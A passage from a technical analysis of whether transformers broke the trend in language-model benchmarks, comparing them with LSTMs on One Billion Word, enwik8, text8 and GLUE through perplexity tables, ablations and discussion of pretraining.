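| Single models, Feb 2016 to Jan 2017 | 0.075 nats | 2.6 years | 0.9 |
| Single models, Dec 2013 to Jan 2017 | 0.196 nats | 1.0 years | −0.7 |
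| Ensembles included, Dec 2013 to Feb 2016 | 0.283 nats | 0.1 years | −2.5 |

A negative number means the record arrived later than the old trend predicted. Using Transformer-XL's result of 21.8, dated January 2019, instead changes the first two jumps only slightly, to 1.3 and −0.7 years.

Neither single-model baseline is good. The longer one mostly reflects the 2016 jump from scaling up LSTMs, which nobody could have repeated every two years at the same cost. The shorter one rests on two points, and the second, the mixture of experts, was trained for only ten passes. The large LSTM's perplexity improved from 34.7 to 30.6 between its tenth pass and its hundredth. If the mixture of experts had improved by the same proportion, it would have reached about 24.7, and the transformer's gain over it would have shrunk to 0.07 nats. That estimate is probably too generous, since a model with billions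 of parameters would overfit sooner, but more training would surely have brought the mixture of experts below 28.0.

The transformer's advantage looks smallest against the ensemble row. Averaging ten LSTMs gave a perplexity of 26.1, and adding a model based on counts of word sequences with gaps, which scored only 52.9 alone, lowered it to 23.7. Three years later, the enlarged transformer was 0.03 nats better than this ensemble, and Transformer-XL was 0.08 nats better. Counting ensembles, the best published score hardly moved between early 2016 and early 2019.

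This is evidence about ensembles more than about transformers. The LSTM ensemble had about 43 billion parameters by OpenCodePapers' count, and its lead of 0.24 nats over the best single LSTM came from combining models that make different mistakes. An ensemble of transformers would presumably have gained something too, and a gain of 0.24 nats would have lowered the perplexity of 23.02 to about 18. OpenCodePapers lists no ensemble on this benchmark after 2016, so from then on the combined series compares an old ensemble with newer single models. Comparing only single models is a fairer way to judge an architecture.

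### Comparisons at equal size

At about one billion parameters, perplexity falls from 30.0 for the LSTM to 23.02 for the transformer, an improvement of 0.26 nats. A transformer with 331 million parameters reaches 25.42, which is still 0.17 nats better than the LSTM.

The smaller transformer is closer to the LSTM in the number of parameters that process context. About 890 million of the LSTM's parameters represented words, mostly in the output layer, which left about 150 million for processing context. Baevski and Auli gave rare words shorter vectors, so the word vectors in their 331-million-parameter model used only about 130 million parameters, leaving 200 million for the layers that process context. The billion-parameter transformer had several times more parameters in those layers, so it matches the LSTM only in total size.

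The models also differed in how long they were trained. Baevski and Auli trained their main models on 128 GPUs for 975,000 updates, or roughly 330 passes over the corpus. They also trained the 331-million-parameter design on 32 GPUs with a quarter of the batch size, or about 80 passes, and it reached a perplexity of 26.75. The large LSTM scored 30.6 after 100 passes, so with similar exposure to the text and processing layers of similar size, the transformer led by 0.13 nats. A version that builds its input vectors from spelling, as the best LSTM did, scored 26.93 against the LSTM's 30.0, a lead of 0.11 nats. In these comparisons, the closest the published runs allow, the transformer's lead is at most half its apparent advantage at one billion parameters.

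At an even smaller scale the lead disappears. Shazeer and colleagues trained transformers of seven sizes for ten passes each:

| Parameters | Perplexity | Improvement over the previous size, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 billion | 35.0 | |
| 0.22 billion | 31.7 | 0.10 |
| 0.37 billion | 28.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.67 billion | 26.8 | 0.08 |
| 1.28 billion | 25.1 | 0.07 |
| 2.48 billion | 24.1 | 0.04 |
| 4.90 billion | 24.0 | 0.00 |

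The smallest transformer had a perplexity of 35.0, no better than the large LSTM's 34.7 after ten passes. This comparison may underestimate small transformers, because Shazeer and colleagues were trying to show how far they could enlarge the model, and they varied only layer width and the number of attention heads. The mixture-of-experts LSTM also did far better than the smallest transformer, with about the same arithmetic per word.

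The transformer was easier to scale up. The 4.9-billion-parameter version took 13 hours to train, while Jozefowicz and colleagues' best LSTMs, already the largest that fitted into a GPU's memory, took weeks. The mixture of experts was a way to scale up recurrent models. It had more parameters in total than any transformer in the series, but applied only a small share of them to each word.

### A gain that does not depend on long context

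Chelba and colleagues warned when they released the One Billion Word corpus that its shuffled sentences made it useless for testing long context. An LSTM can carry information across a single sentence without much trouble, so any gain the transformer made on this benchmark came from predicting better from the same few words.

Dai and colleagues chose One Billion Word for an ablation because its earlier sentences don't help predict later ones. When they removed the memory that Transformer-XL carries from one segment to the next, perplexity still rose from 25.2 to 27.1, or 0.07 nats. They attributed the increase to fixed-length segments, which cut some sentences in two and leave a model without memory unable to see the first half. Baevski and Auli avoided the problem by feeding in whole sentences.

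Word representation explains little of the gain on One Billion Word either. Replacing fixed-length input vectors with tied adaptive ones lowered the transformer's perplexity only from 27.20 to 26.75, or 0.02 nats per word. On WikiText-103, adaptive inputs and outputs had contributed a large share of the fall in perplexity.

Self-attention may not have been essential. OpenCodePapers lists DynamicConv, a January 2019 network that replaces self-attention with convolutions whose weights depend on the current word. With about 340 million parameters, it reached a perplexity of 26.67, about the same as the 26.75 of Baevski and Auli's transformer trained on 32 GPUs and better than every individual LSTM in the series. With only a sentence of context, a deep network that trains in parallel seems to do about equally well with either mechanism.

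The contrast with WikiText-103 fits this reading. A transformer led a recurrent network of equal size by 0.32 nats on WikiText-103, compared with 0.11 to 0.17 in the closer matches on One Billion Word. Some of the difference presumably comes from the value of long context. The recurrent baseline on WikiText-103 was also weaker, having trained for 12 hours on one GPU, while the LSTM on One Billion Word trained for three weeks on 32.

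### How the benchmark faded

By late 2018 the corpus had become too small for the largest models. In Shazeer and colleagues' series of models, the last doubling of parameters gained almost nothing, and they suspected overfitting. On a Wikipedia collection of five billion tokens, the same doubling still lowered the loss by 0.04 nats. Researchers were also turning to models trained on broad web text, which did poorly on the benchmark's shuffled news sentences. GPT-2, for example, had a perplexity of 42.16.

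Few later entries improved on Transformer-XL. OpenCodePapers lists OmniNet, a transformer variant, at 21.5 in March 2021, an improvement of 0.01 nats in just over two years. The best score on its list is 20.09, set in June 2024 by an ordinary word-by-word model. That model was the baseline in a paper on diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several steps. The paper's diffusion model scored 23.00.

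Some of these later scores probably do not belong in the series. *H-Transformer-1D* (2021) reports the lowest perplexity to date, with a fifth of Transformer-XL's parameters, and OpenCodePapers gives 20.25 for its larger model. The smaller model has 53 million parameters and uses vectors of 512 numbers. One such vector for each word in the benchmark's full vocabulary would take about 400 million parameters, so the model must have used a much smaller vocabulary. Unless its developers converted the result back to whole words, the score is for an easier task. *Differentiable Window for Dynamic Local Attention* (2020) used a vocabulary of 32,000 words and reported 44.00 for its best model and 46.37 for a standard transformer. Both scores are worse than that of a medium-sized 2016 LSTM that used the full vocabulary, because the experiment was a short side test of a translation method.

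*No News is Good News* (Ngo, Araújo et al., 2021) argued for dropping the benchmark. The benchmark's articles date from 2011 or earlier, and some contain harmful text. News also changes, so a model scores better if its training text covers the events and people of that period. A model trained on more recent text is therefore at a disadvantage unrelated to how well it models language.

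## Character-level records on enwik8 and text8

A transformer set records on both character-level benchmarks in August 2018, a month before the fall in perplexity on WikiText-103, and another improved on them in January 2019. On enwik8, the first scored 0.17 bits per character lower than the best LSTM whose weights stayed fixed during testing, but only 0.02 lower than the best LSTM that used dynamic evaluation.

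The table gives the main results in bits per character. Several teams later replaced the scores in their papers with better ones, so "by" marks the date of the version that contains the score.

| Model | Date | Parameters | enwik8 | enwik8, dynamic evaluation | text8 | text8, dynamic evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-normalised LSTM | Mar 2016 | 16 million | | | 1.36 | |
| Multiplicative-integration LSTM | June 2016 | 17 million | 1.44 | | | |
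| Hierarchical multiscale LSTM | by Mar 2017 | 35 million | 1.32 | | 1.29 | |
| Fast-slow LSTM | May 2017 | 47 million | 1.25 | | | |
| Recurrent highway network | by July 2017 | 46 million | 1.27 | | 1.27 | |
| Multiplicative LSTM | Sept 2017 | 46 million | 1.24 | 1.08 | 1.27 | 1.19 |
| AWD-LSTM | Mar 2018 | 47 million | 1.23 | | | |
| 64-layer transformer | Aug 2018 | 235 million | 1.06 | | 1.13 | |
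| Transformer-XL | Jan 2019 | 277 million | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| Transformer with adaptive attention span | May 2019 | 209 million | 0.98 | | 1.07 | |
| Compressive Transformer | Nov 2019 | 277 million | 0.97 | | | |

### Recurrent networks before the transformer

Most of the records set by recurrent networks came with a new design. The network in *Hierarchical Multiscale Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) learns to detect the ends of segments such as words, and updates its upper layers only at those points. The network in *Recurrent Highway Networks* (Zilly, Srivastava and colleagues, 2016) updates its hidden state ten times for every character.

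Krause, Murray and colleagues (2016), in *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling*, let the current character change how the network carries its memory forward. An ordinary LSTM multiplies the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$ by the same weights whatever the character is. The multiplicative LSTM first computes

$$m_t=(W_{mx}x_t)\odot(W_{mh}h_{t-1})$$

and uses $m_t$ in place of $h_{t-1}$. Here $x_t$ is the current character, the $W$s are learned matrices, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The aim was to help the network recover from surprises. In an early test, the multiplicative LSTM led a two-layer LSTM by 0.11 bits overall, but by 0.22 bits on the character right after a surprising one.

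Regularisation and size mattered at least as much as these designs. Without dropout, a multiplicative LSTM with 22 million parameters scored 1.44 on enwik8. Variational dropout improved this to 1.28, and doubling the parameters brought it to 1.24. In March 2018 Merity and colleagues scored 1.232 with AWD-LSTM, which uses the ordinary LSTM equations. That was 0.23 bits better than the 1.461 that *HyperNetworks* (2016) had reported for an ordinary LSTM with 18 million parameters. The improvement came from making the same architecture larger and training it better, and it exceeded the first transformer's gain.

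The quasi-recurrent network, a faster alternative to the LSTM, had set a record on WikiText-103 but did poorly on enwik8. With 26 million parameters it scored 1.336, worse than the 1.31 a highway network had reached with 23 million. Merity and colleagues, who trained the quasi-recurrent network, suspected that predicting characters needs the full matrix multiplication between time steps that it leaves out.

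### How a 64-layer transformer became trainable

In *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention*, Al-Rfou, Choe and colleagues (2018) built a much deeper transformer than earlier researchers had. Their 64-layer model takes a passage of 512 characters and converts each character into a vector of 512 numbers. The training passages come from random places in the corpus, and no information carries over from one to the next.

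In their first experiments, networks with more than ten layers learned slowly and predicted poorly. The error signal starts at the top of the network and has to travel down through every layer. Al-Rfou and colleagues added three auxiliary losses, which are extra prediction tasks that count towards the training loss:

- Multiple positions: the model predicts the next character at all 512 positions, not just after the last one.
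- Intermediate layers: every layer makes its own predictions, so the lower layers get a direct error signal. Training drops these losses one layer at a time from the bottom up, and by the halfway point only the top layer's remain.
- Multiple targets: at each position the model also predicts the character after next, with half the weight.

They also gave each layer its own learned signal for the position of each character, in case the usual signal, added once at the bottom, got lost on the way up. Removing these features one at a time gave the following scores on text8's validation set:

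| Change to the 64-layer model | Bits per character | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.062 | |
| Without multiple positions | 2.482 | 1.420 |
| Without intermediate-layer losses | 1.158 | 0.096 |
| Without position signals in every layer | 1.069 | 0.007 |
| Without multiple targets | 1.068 | 0.006 |

The first loss has by far the largest effect, but it is the usual way to train a transformer language model. Without it, the model learns from one prediction per passage instead of 512. The intermediate-layer losses were the important addition. The full model scored about 0.07 bits worse on the test set than on the validation set, so without these losses its test score would probably have been about 1.23, worse than the 1.18 of a 12-layer version. But Al-Rfou and colleagues did not retune the model after each removal, so the table may exaggerate the effects.

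Overfitting was a problem too, since the model had more than twice as many parameters as the corpus had training characters. The model used a dropout rate of 0.55, while the best rate on enwik9, a Wikipedia file ten times as large, was 0.1.

### The size of the first step

AI Impacts' method gives these results for August 2018:

| Earlier series | Earlier fall per year | Transformer's gain | Jump in years |
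|---|---|---|---|
| enwik8, fixed weights, June 2016 to Mar 2018 | 0.12 bits | 0.17 bits | 1.0 |
| enwik8, fixed weights, Aug 2013 to Mar 2018 | 0.10 bits | 0.17 bits | 1.4 |
| text8, fixed weights, Mar 2016 to July 2017 | 0.07 bits | 0.14 bits | 1.0 |
| enwik8, dynamic evaluation included, Aug 2013 to Sept 2017 | 0.06 bits | 0.02 bits | −0.6 |
| text8, dynamic evaluation included, Mar 2016 to Sept 2017 | 0.11 bits | 0.06 bits | −0.4 |

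Among models whose weights stay fixed during testing, the transformer was a year or so ahead of the trend on both files, but it was slightly behind if the series includes results with dynamic evaluation. The second comparison is unfair because Al-Rfou and colleagues did not use dynamic evaluation with their transformer.

Revised papers can distort the result even more. The multiplicative LSTM first appeared in September 2016 with a score of 1.42, and its 1.24 came about a year later. If the 1.24 were assigned to the original date, the record would seem to improve by only 0.008 bits over the next 18 months. At that rate, the transformer's jump would represent almost 32 years of progress, well past AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but only because of the dating error.

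Most of the 64-layer model's gain over the LSTMs did not depend on its having five times as many parameters. The 12-layer version had 44 million parameters, slightly fewer than the best LSTMs, and scored 1.11 bits per character on enwik8 and 1.18 on text8. These scores were 0.12 and 0.09 bits better than those of the best LSTMs with fixed weights, and the 64-layer model improved on them by another 0.05 on each file. At six characters per word, the 0.09-bit gain on text8 equals about 0.37 nats per word, close to the 0.32 nats by which Transformer-XL beat a recurrent network of equal size on WikiText-103.

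The 12-layer transformer was trained for much longer, though. It took eight million steps, or about 730 passes over the corpus, while AWD-LSTM made 50 passes in two days on a single GPU. Nobody seems to have trained an LSTM comparably on these files, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.12-bit gap would remain with comparable training.

Al-Rfou and colleagues also varied how much preceding text the 64-layer model used to predict each character of text8. With 64 characters, or about 11 words, it scored 1.26, matching the best LSTMs with fixed weights. It scored 1.20 with 128 characters and 1.13 with the full 512. Its lead over the LSTMs therefore came from text between about 11 and 85 words back.

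### The second step, without a fixed context

Five months later, Transformer-XL, which keeps a memory of earlier segments, lowered the records by another 0.07 bits on enwik8 and 0.05 on text8. Dai and colleagues let it attend to 784 characters in training and 3,800 in testing. It needed no auxiliary losses, and its 12-layer version matched the 64-layer transformer on enwik8 with about a sixth of the parameters.

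Most of the second step seems to come from the new design rather than from a larger model, since the record-setting Transformer-XL was only 18% larger than the 64-layer transformer. Smaller models show the progress at roughly constant size:

| Model with about 40 million parameters | Date | enwik8 |
|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | Mar 2018 | 1.23 |
| 12-layer transformer | Aug 2018 | 1.11 |
| 12-layer Transformer-XL | Jan 2019 | 1.06 |
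| 12-layer transformer with adaptive attention span | May 2019 | 1.02 |

Al-Rfou and colleagues had tried a context of 1,024 characters and found no improvement over 512. The later results suggest that this limit came from their model or its training, not from the text.

In April 2019, *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* made it possible to compare transformers and LSTMs under equal rules. Dynamic evaluation improved Transformer-XL from 0.993 to 0.940 on enwik8 and from 1.085 to 1.038 on text8. These gains of about 0.05 bits are smaller than the 0.16 and 0.08 that Krause and colleagues had obtained for the multiplicative LSTM, apparently because a transformer already picks up some of the repetition that dynamic evaluation exploits. With fixed weights, Transformer-XL leads the best LSTMs by 0.24 bits on enwik8 and 0.19 on text8. When both models adapt to the test text through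 dynamic evaluation, its lead over the multiplicative LSTM is smaller, at 0.14 and 0.15.

### Adaptive attention span and slower progress

To make long contexts cheaper, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Attention Span in Transformers*, let each attention head learn how far back to look. They multiplied the attention weight for a character at distance $x$ by a mask:

$$m_z(x)=\min\left[\max\left[\frac{R+z-x}{R},\,0\right],\,1\right]$$

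The mask is 1 up to a distance of $z$, falls to zero over the next $R=32$ characters, and stays there. Training adjusts $z$ for each head, and a small penalty on $z$ keeps the span short unless a longer one improves the predictions.

Attention spans could reach 8,192 characters, but they averaged only 245 in the large text8 model. In a smaller model, the five lowest layers used the minimum span while a few higher heads used spans of several thousand characters, so long context was useful but only in a few heads. On enwik8, the large model took 181 million operations to predict a character, compared with 438 million for Transformer-XL and 120 billion for the 64-layer transformer, which recomputes its whole context for each prediction. Training the small models still took two to three days on eight GPUs, roughly ten times the GPU time of AWD-LSTM.

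Scores improved little after the second step, much as progress on WikiText-103 slowed after its jump. The enwik8 record fell by 0.02 bits between January and November 2019, a fifth of the rate before the transformer. By then, adjustments to training mattered as much as new designs. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (2019), which set the November record by storing older memories in compressed form, also retrained Transformer-XL. Updating the weights less often late in training improved Transformer-XL's score from 0.995 to 0.984. *Improving Transformer Models by Reordering their Sublayers* (2019) lowered the adaptive-span model's enwik8 score by 0.007 bits by reordering its attention and feed-forward layers, but the text8 score did not improve beyond random variation.

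### Compression programs on the same file

The enwik8 file comes from the Hutter Prize, a competition for compressing Wikipedia text. Prediction and compression are closely related because a program can store a character it predicted with probability $p$ in about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. A compressed file's size can therefore be converted into bits per character.

Compression programs outperformed single neural networks with fixed weights until 2018. *Hierarchical Multiscale Recurrent Neural Networks* reported a score of 1.32, behind the 1.28 of decomp8, a 2009 program. In April 2017 Byron Knoll released version 13 of cmix, which reached 1.225, slightly better than AWD-LSTM scored a year later. *Fast-Slow Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) beat cmix only by averaging two networks, which together scored 1.20. The 64-layer transformer then beat cmix by 0.17 bits with a single network.

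These comparisons favour the neural networks, which were scored on the last five million bytes after many passes over the first 90 million. A compressor has to learn from the file as it compresses it, without having seen the text before, and the cmix score appears to cover all 100 million bytes.

Results are closer between compressors that run under the same rules, where the transformer has to learn from scratch in a single run. According to *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, the transformer-based program nncp compresses enwik8 to 14.9 million bytes, or 1.19 bits per character. A later version of cmix, which takes the older approach of combining the predictions of many separate models, compresses it to 14.6 million bytes, or 1.17 bits per character. On the larger enwik9 file, nncp does better, with 0.85 bits per character against 0.86 for cmix.

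## GLUE, GPT-2 and the separation of architecture from pretraining

Most records on the language-modeling corpora belong to models trained on a single corpus. In 2018 developers had growing success with pretraining, which meant training a model on a large body of general text and then adapting it to particular tasks. Scores on tests of language understanding rose quickly. The transformer doesn't account for the whole rise, because pretraining also works on an LSTM, although the best-known pretrained models were transformers. In the most direct comparison from that year, pretraining raised the average score by 14.8 points, while using a transformer instead of an LSTM raised it by 5.6.

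### The GLUE record

Wang and colleagues built GLUE's nine tasks from existing datasets, with between 634 and 393,000 training examples each. The maximum score is 100. The table lists the main entries.

| System | Date | Parameters in the pretrained model | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with pretrained word vectors only | Apr 2018 | | 63.9 |
| LSTM with ELMo, trained on all tasks jointly | Apr 2018 | 94 million | 70.0 |
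| GPT | June 2018 | 117 million | 72.8 |
| BERT-Large | Oct 2018 | 340 million | 80.5 |
| BERT variant trained on several tasks jointly | by May 2019 | | 83.9 |
| XLNet | June 2019 | about 340 million | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa | July 2019 | about 360 million | 88.5 |

ELMo is a pair of pretrained LSTMs, and every model below it in the table is a transformer. In October 2019, Google's T5, a transformer with 11 billion parameters, raised the score to about 90.

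The GLUE scores can't show whether the transformer broke a trend, because there was no trend yet. GLUE was released after the transformer and only two months before GPT. The earlier entries are GLUE's own baselines, which were not tuned for each task. The size of GPT's improvement over the ELMo baseline is also uncertain, because different papers report that baseline as 66.5, 68.9 or 70.0, depending on the version.

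*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) lists the best result any system had achieved on each individual task before GPT. These results average 74.0, with one task left out and another counted twice. Averaged the same way, GPT scores 75.1 and BERT-Large 82.1. GPT therefore beat the best earlier specialist systems by only about a point on average, and it lost to LSTMs on two tasks. A multiplicative LSTM scored 93.2 on the sentiment of film reviews against GPT's 91.3, and an LSTM trained on several tasks scored 61.7 on a small inference dataset against GPT's 56.0. The larger gain came with BERT-Large, which appeared sixteen months after the transformer and scored seven points above GPT.

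### When the systems passed the human baseline

Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, estimated human performance on GLUE at 87.1. They gave crowdworkers brief instructions and 20 examples per task, had five workers label each of up to 500 test examples, and took the majority answer. On 24 May 2019 the best system scored 83.9. By early July XLNet had reached 88.4, passing the human estimate about two years after the transformer was introduced and little more than a year after GLUE's release.

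The human figure is a low estimate. At judging whether two Quora posts are duplicates, BERT beat the crowdworkers by more than 12 points on one measure, apparently because it had 364,000 examples to learn the dataset's labelling patterns from. At judging whether sentences are grammatical, the workers scored 66.4, while linguistics doctoral students in an earlier study scored 71.3. When Nangia and Bowman kept only the examples on which all five workers agreed, the human average rose to 93.7 and BERT's to 83.5.

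The date when systems passed the human score on GLUE also depends on one small task, identifying which noun a pronoun refers to. For the first year, no system beat the 65.1% accuracy available from always giving the more common answer. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun et al., 2019) reports that a method of generating extra training examples then raised accuracy to 90.4%. That increase adds 2.8 points to the GLUE average, about twice the margin by which XLNet passed the human score. The paper also notes that systems still did poorly on GLUE's separate diagnostic set of hard inferences, with a correlation of 0.42 against 0.80 for people. It therefore introduced a harder benchmark, though *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that the new benchmark's human baselines are unreliable too.

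### How ELMo, GPT and BERT learn and how developers apply them

ELMo consists of two LSTM language models, each with two layers. One predicts every word from the words before it, and the other predicts it from the words after it. Both learn from the One Billion Word corpus. To apply ELMo, a developer runs a sentence through both models and collects the vectors that each layer produces at each word. The vector for word $k$ is a weighted average over the layers:

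$$\text{ELMo}_k=\gamma\sum_{j=0}^{L}s_j\,h_{k,j}$$

Here $h_{k,j}$ is the concatenation of the forward and backward vectors at layer $j$, and training on the task sets the weights $s_j$ and the scale $\gamma$. The resulting vectors replace ordinary word vectors in a separate network built for the task, while ELMo's own weights stay fixed.

GPT is a 12-layer transformer that predicts the next token from the tokens before it. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained it for 100 passes over more than 7,000 unpublished books. They chose books partly because the sentences are in their original order, unlike those in One Billion Word. They then fine-tuned the entire network on each task. For example, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they joined the two with a marker between them, fed them in as one text, and added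 a single layer that turned the last position's vector into an answer. Three passes over the labelled data were usually enough.

BERT can use words on both sides. A model that predicts "are" in "The boxes in the old cupboard are empty" from left to right never has access to "empty". Devlin and colleagues instead chose 15% of the tokens at random and trained the network to recover them from the rest of the passage. If $m_t$ is 1 for the chosen tokens and 0 for the others, and $\hat{x}$ is the altered text, training minimises

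$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}m_t\log p(x_t\mid\hat{x})$$

BERT was pretrained to predict tokens chosen at random from a text. Pretraining replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a mask token, replaced 10% with random tokens and left 10% unchanged. The mask token never appears in the later tasks, and if every chosen token were masked, the network would learn useful representations only for masked tokens. BERT was also trained to predict whether one passage followed another in the original text. The training data comprised 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia. BERT had two versions, one with 110 million parameters, chosen to match GPT's size, and one with 340 million. Fine-tuning works as in GPT and takes at most an hour on a single Google Cloud TPU.

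Pretraining greatly reduces the need for labelled examples. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT-Large on at most 1,000 examples per task, it scored 70.7 on GLUE, the same as the best ELMo baseline trained on the full training sets.

### GPT with an LSTM, and GPT without pretraining

ELMo, GPT and BERT differ in architecture, size, training text, training objective and method of application, so we can't separate the effects of these factors using the GLUE record. Radford and colleagues partly separated them by testing two variants of GPT. One replaced the transformer with an LSTM and kept the rest of the procedure the same, and the other trained the transformer directly on each task without pretraining.

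| Task | Training examples | Full GPT | LSTM, pretrained | Transformer, not pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | 45.4 | 30.3 | 18.9 |
| Is the film review positive? | 67,000 | 91.3 | 90.5 | 84.0 |
| Do two news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | 82.3 | 83.2 | 79.4 |
| How similar are two sentences? | 7,000 | 82.0 | 71.8 | 30.9 |
| Are two questions duplicates? | 364,000 | 70.3 | 68.1 | 65.5 |
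| Does one sentence follow from another? (large set) | 393,000 | 81.8 | 73.7 | 75.7 |
| Does the sentence answer the question? | 105,000 | 88.1 | 81.1 | 71.2 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (small set) | 2,500 | 56.0 | 54.6 | 53.8 |
| Average | | 74.7 | 69.1 | 59.9 |

The average falls by 5.6 points without the transformer and by 14.8 without pretraining.

Sentence similarity accounts for 6.4 of the 14.8 points attributed to pretraining, because the transformer without pretraining failed almost completely at that task. Leaving it out reduces the effect of pretraining to 9.5 points and that of the architecture to 4.8.

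The ranking also depends on how much labelled data a task has. On the larger inference dataset, which has 393,000 examples, the transformer without pretraining beat the pretrained LSTM by two points, so architecture mattered more than pretraining. On a task with 7,000 examples, the transformer was of little use without pretraining.

Radford and colleagues did not test an LSTM without pretraining, so it isn't clear how the effects of architecture and pretraining combine. The closest substitute is the simplest LSTM in the GLUE paper, which averages 63.4 on the same eight tasks. The transformer without pretraining averages 59.9, but the LSTM used pretrained word vectors and read sentences in both directions. If a plain LSTM in GPT's setup would have scored about 60, then pretraining added about nine points to the LSTM's score and almost fifteen to the transformer's. The transformer's entire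 5.6-point advantage over the LSTM would then come from benefiting more from pretraining.

The LSTM was probably not as good as it could have been. Its single layer of 2,048 units had about 23 million parameters, if its input vectors were as long as the transformer's, while the transformer's twelve layers had 85 million. Radford and colleagues describe no separate tuning for the LSTM, and the settings they give suit a transformer. On Penn Treebank, careful tuning had moved the LSTM from last to first among three recurrent designs, so a deeper and better-tuned LSTM might well have narrowed the gap here. But a fair comparison would also have to include training time, and a large LSTM would have taken much longer to make 100 passes over the books.

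Differences of two or three points on individual tasks mean little in this experiment. GPT's fine-tuning included some continued training on next-word prediction. Removing it raised the average score only from 74.7 to 75.0, but raised the scores on two of the small datasets by about 2.5 points each.

### Pretrained networks without self-attention

In August 2018, a comparison with a stronger LSTM gave a different result. For *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) built versions of ELMo with LSTMs, gated convolutions and transformers. They trained each version on One Billion Word, then froze it and fed its vectors to the same task networks. The baseline is GloVe, a set of pretrained word vectors that ignore context.

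| Source of word vectors | Parameters in the context layers | Perplexity | Inference | Semantic roles | Parsing | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | | | 77.0 | 81.4 | 91.8 | 89.9 |
| LSTM, 2 layers | 76 million | 39.7 | 79.6 | 84.6 | 93.9 | 91.7 |
| LSTM, 4 layers | 151 million | 37.5 | 80.1 | 84.7 | 93.9 | 91.5 |
| Transformer, 6 layers | 38 million | 40.7 | 79.4 | 84.1 | 93.7 | 91.1 |
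| Gated convolution, 16 layers | 67 million | 44.5 | 78.3 | 84.1 | 92.9 | 91.2 |

The LSTMs did best on all four tasks (judging inference, finding who did what to whom, parsing sentences and recognising names), but they beat the transformer by only 0.2 to 0.7 points. Pretraining mattered more than architecture. The transformer beat GloVe by 1.2 to 2.7 points, and even the convolutional network, the weakest of the four networks on most tasks, beat GloVe on every task.

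Peters and colleagues aimed for models that predicted text about equally well, not for the best each architecture could do. The transformer came close to the two-layer LSTM with half as many parameters in its context layers, and it processed text three to five times as fast, partly because the LSTM's software was less optimised. The set-up probably favoured the LSTMs in other ways, since One Billion Word provides no context beyond the sentence. Most of the task networks also contained their own LSTMs, which could make up for whatever the pretrained vectors lacked. Fine-tuning a whole transformer, as in GPT, does not use these additional LSTMs.

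The BERT paper compared fine-tuning with using the model as a fixed source of vectors for an LSTM, as in ELMo. On named-entity recognition, the smaller BERT scored 96.4 on the development set when fine-tuned and 96.1 with fixed vectors. Because the difference on this task was small, Peters and colleagues' results are probably not due to the use of fixed vectors alone.

A pretrained LSTM was nearly as good as BERT at judging sentiment in longer texts. ULMFiT, a 2018 method that pretrains and then fine-tunes an LSTM, misclassified 4.6% of film reviews in a standard dataset. *XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) lists a 24-layer BERT at 4.51% and its own model at 3.20%. On restaurant and business reviews sorted into five grades, the error rates were 29.98% for ULMFiT, 29.32% for BERT and 27.05% for XLNet. The transformer's lead was larger on tasks that compare two sentences. GPT's ablation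 shows the same pattern, with a difference of 0.8 points on film reviews and 7 to 10 points on three of the sentence-pair tasks.

Self-attention has an obvious advantage when a model has to compare two texts, because a transformer given both as one sequence can relate every word of one directly to every word of the other. In support of this explanation, Tay and colleagues reported in 2021 that pretrained convolutional networks could compete with pretrained transformers, and sometimes beat them, but were clearly weaker on tasks that require relating one passage to another. A year later, however, Junxiong Wang and colleagues matched BERT's accuracy on GLUE with a state-space model that had multiplicative gates but no attention. Self-attention was therefore not the only way to get these results, though it may have been the first convenient one.

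### How far GLUE scores rose within the transformer family

After GPT, the GLUE score rose by another 15.7 points in thirteen months, and every leading system was a transformer. Most of the gain came from changes in the training task, amount of text, training length and model size.

The smaller BERT has nearly the same architecture as GPT, except that its attention runs in both directions. On Devlin and colleagues' average it scored 79.6 against GPT's 75.1. Tripling the parameters brought the score to 82.1. About two-thirds of BERT's lead over GPT therefore came at equal size. More text explains some of this, since BERT had Wikipedia as well as books. To isolate the effect of the training exercise, Devlin and colleagues retrained the smaller BERT on the same text with parts of the procedure removed:

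| Version | Inference | Answer sentences | News paraphrases | Film reviews | Finding answers in a passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
| Without judging whether texts follow each other | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| Also predicting left to right, like GPT | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |
| The same, with an LSTM added for each task | 82.1 | 84.1 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 84.9 |

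Switching from filling in blanks to left-to-right prediction lowered the average score on the four GLUE tasks by 3.0 points, mostly because of a drop in recognizing paraphrases in news text. It lowered the score for finding answers in a passage by 10.1 points, because the model needs the words after a position to judge whether an answer starts there. Adding a bidirectional LSTM recovered most of the loss on answer-finding but did not help on GLUE. For these tasks, the direction of prediction mattered roughly as much as the choice between an LSTM and a transformer had in GPT's ablation.

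Larger models did better even on tasks with few training examples. When Devlin and colleagues increased the number of layers from 3 to 24 and also widened them, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.6% on natural language inference and from 79.8% to 87.8% on identifying paraphrases in news text, a task with only about 3,600 training examples. Perplexity at filling in blanks fell from 5.84 to 3.23. These perplexities are not comparable with those in language-modeling benchmarks, because filling in a blank with text on both sides is much easier than predicting the next word.

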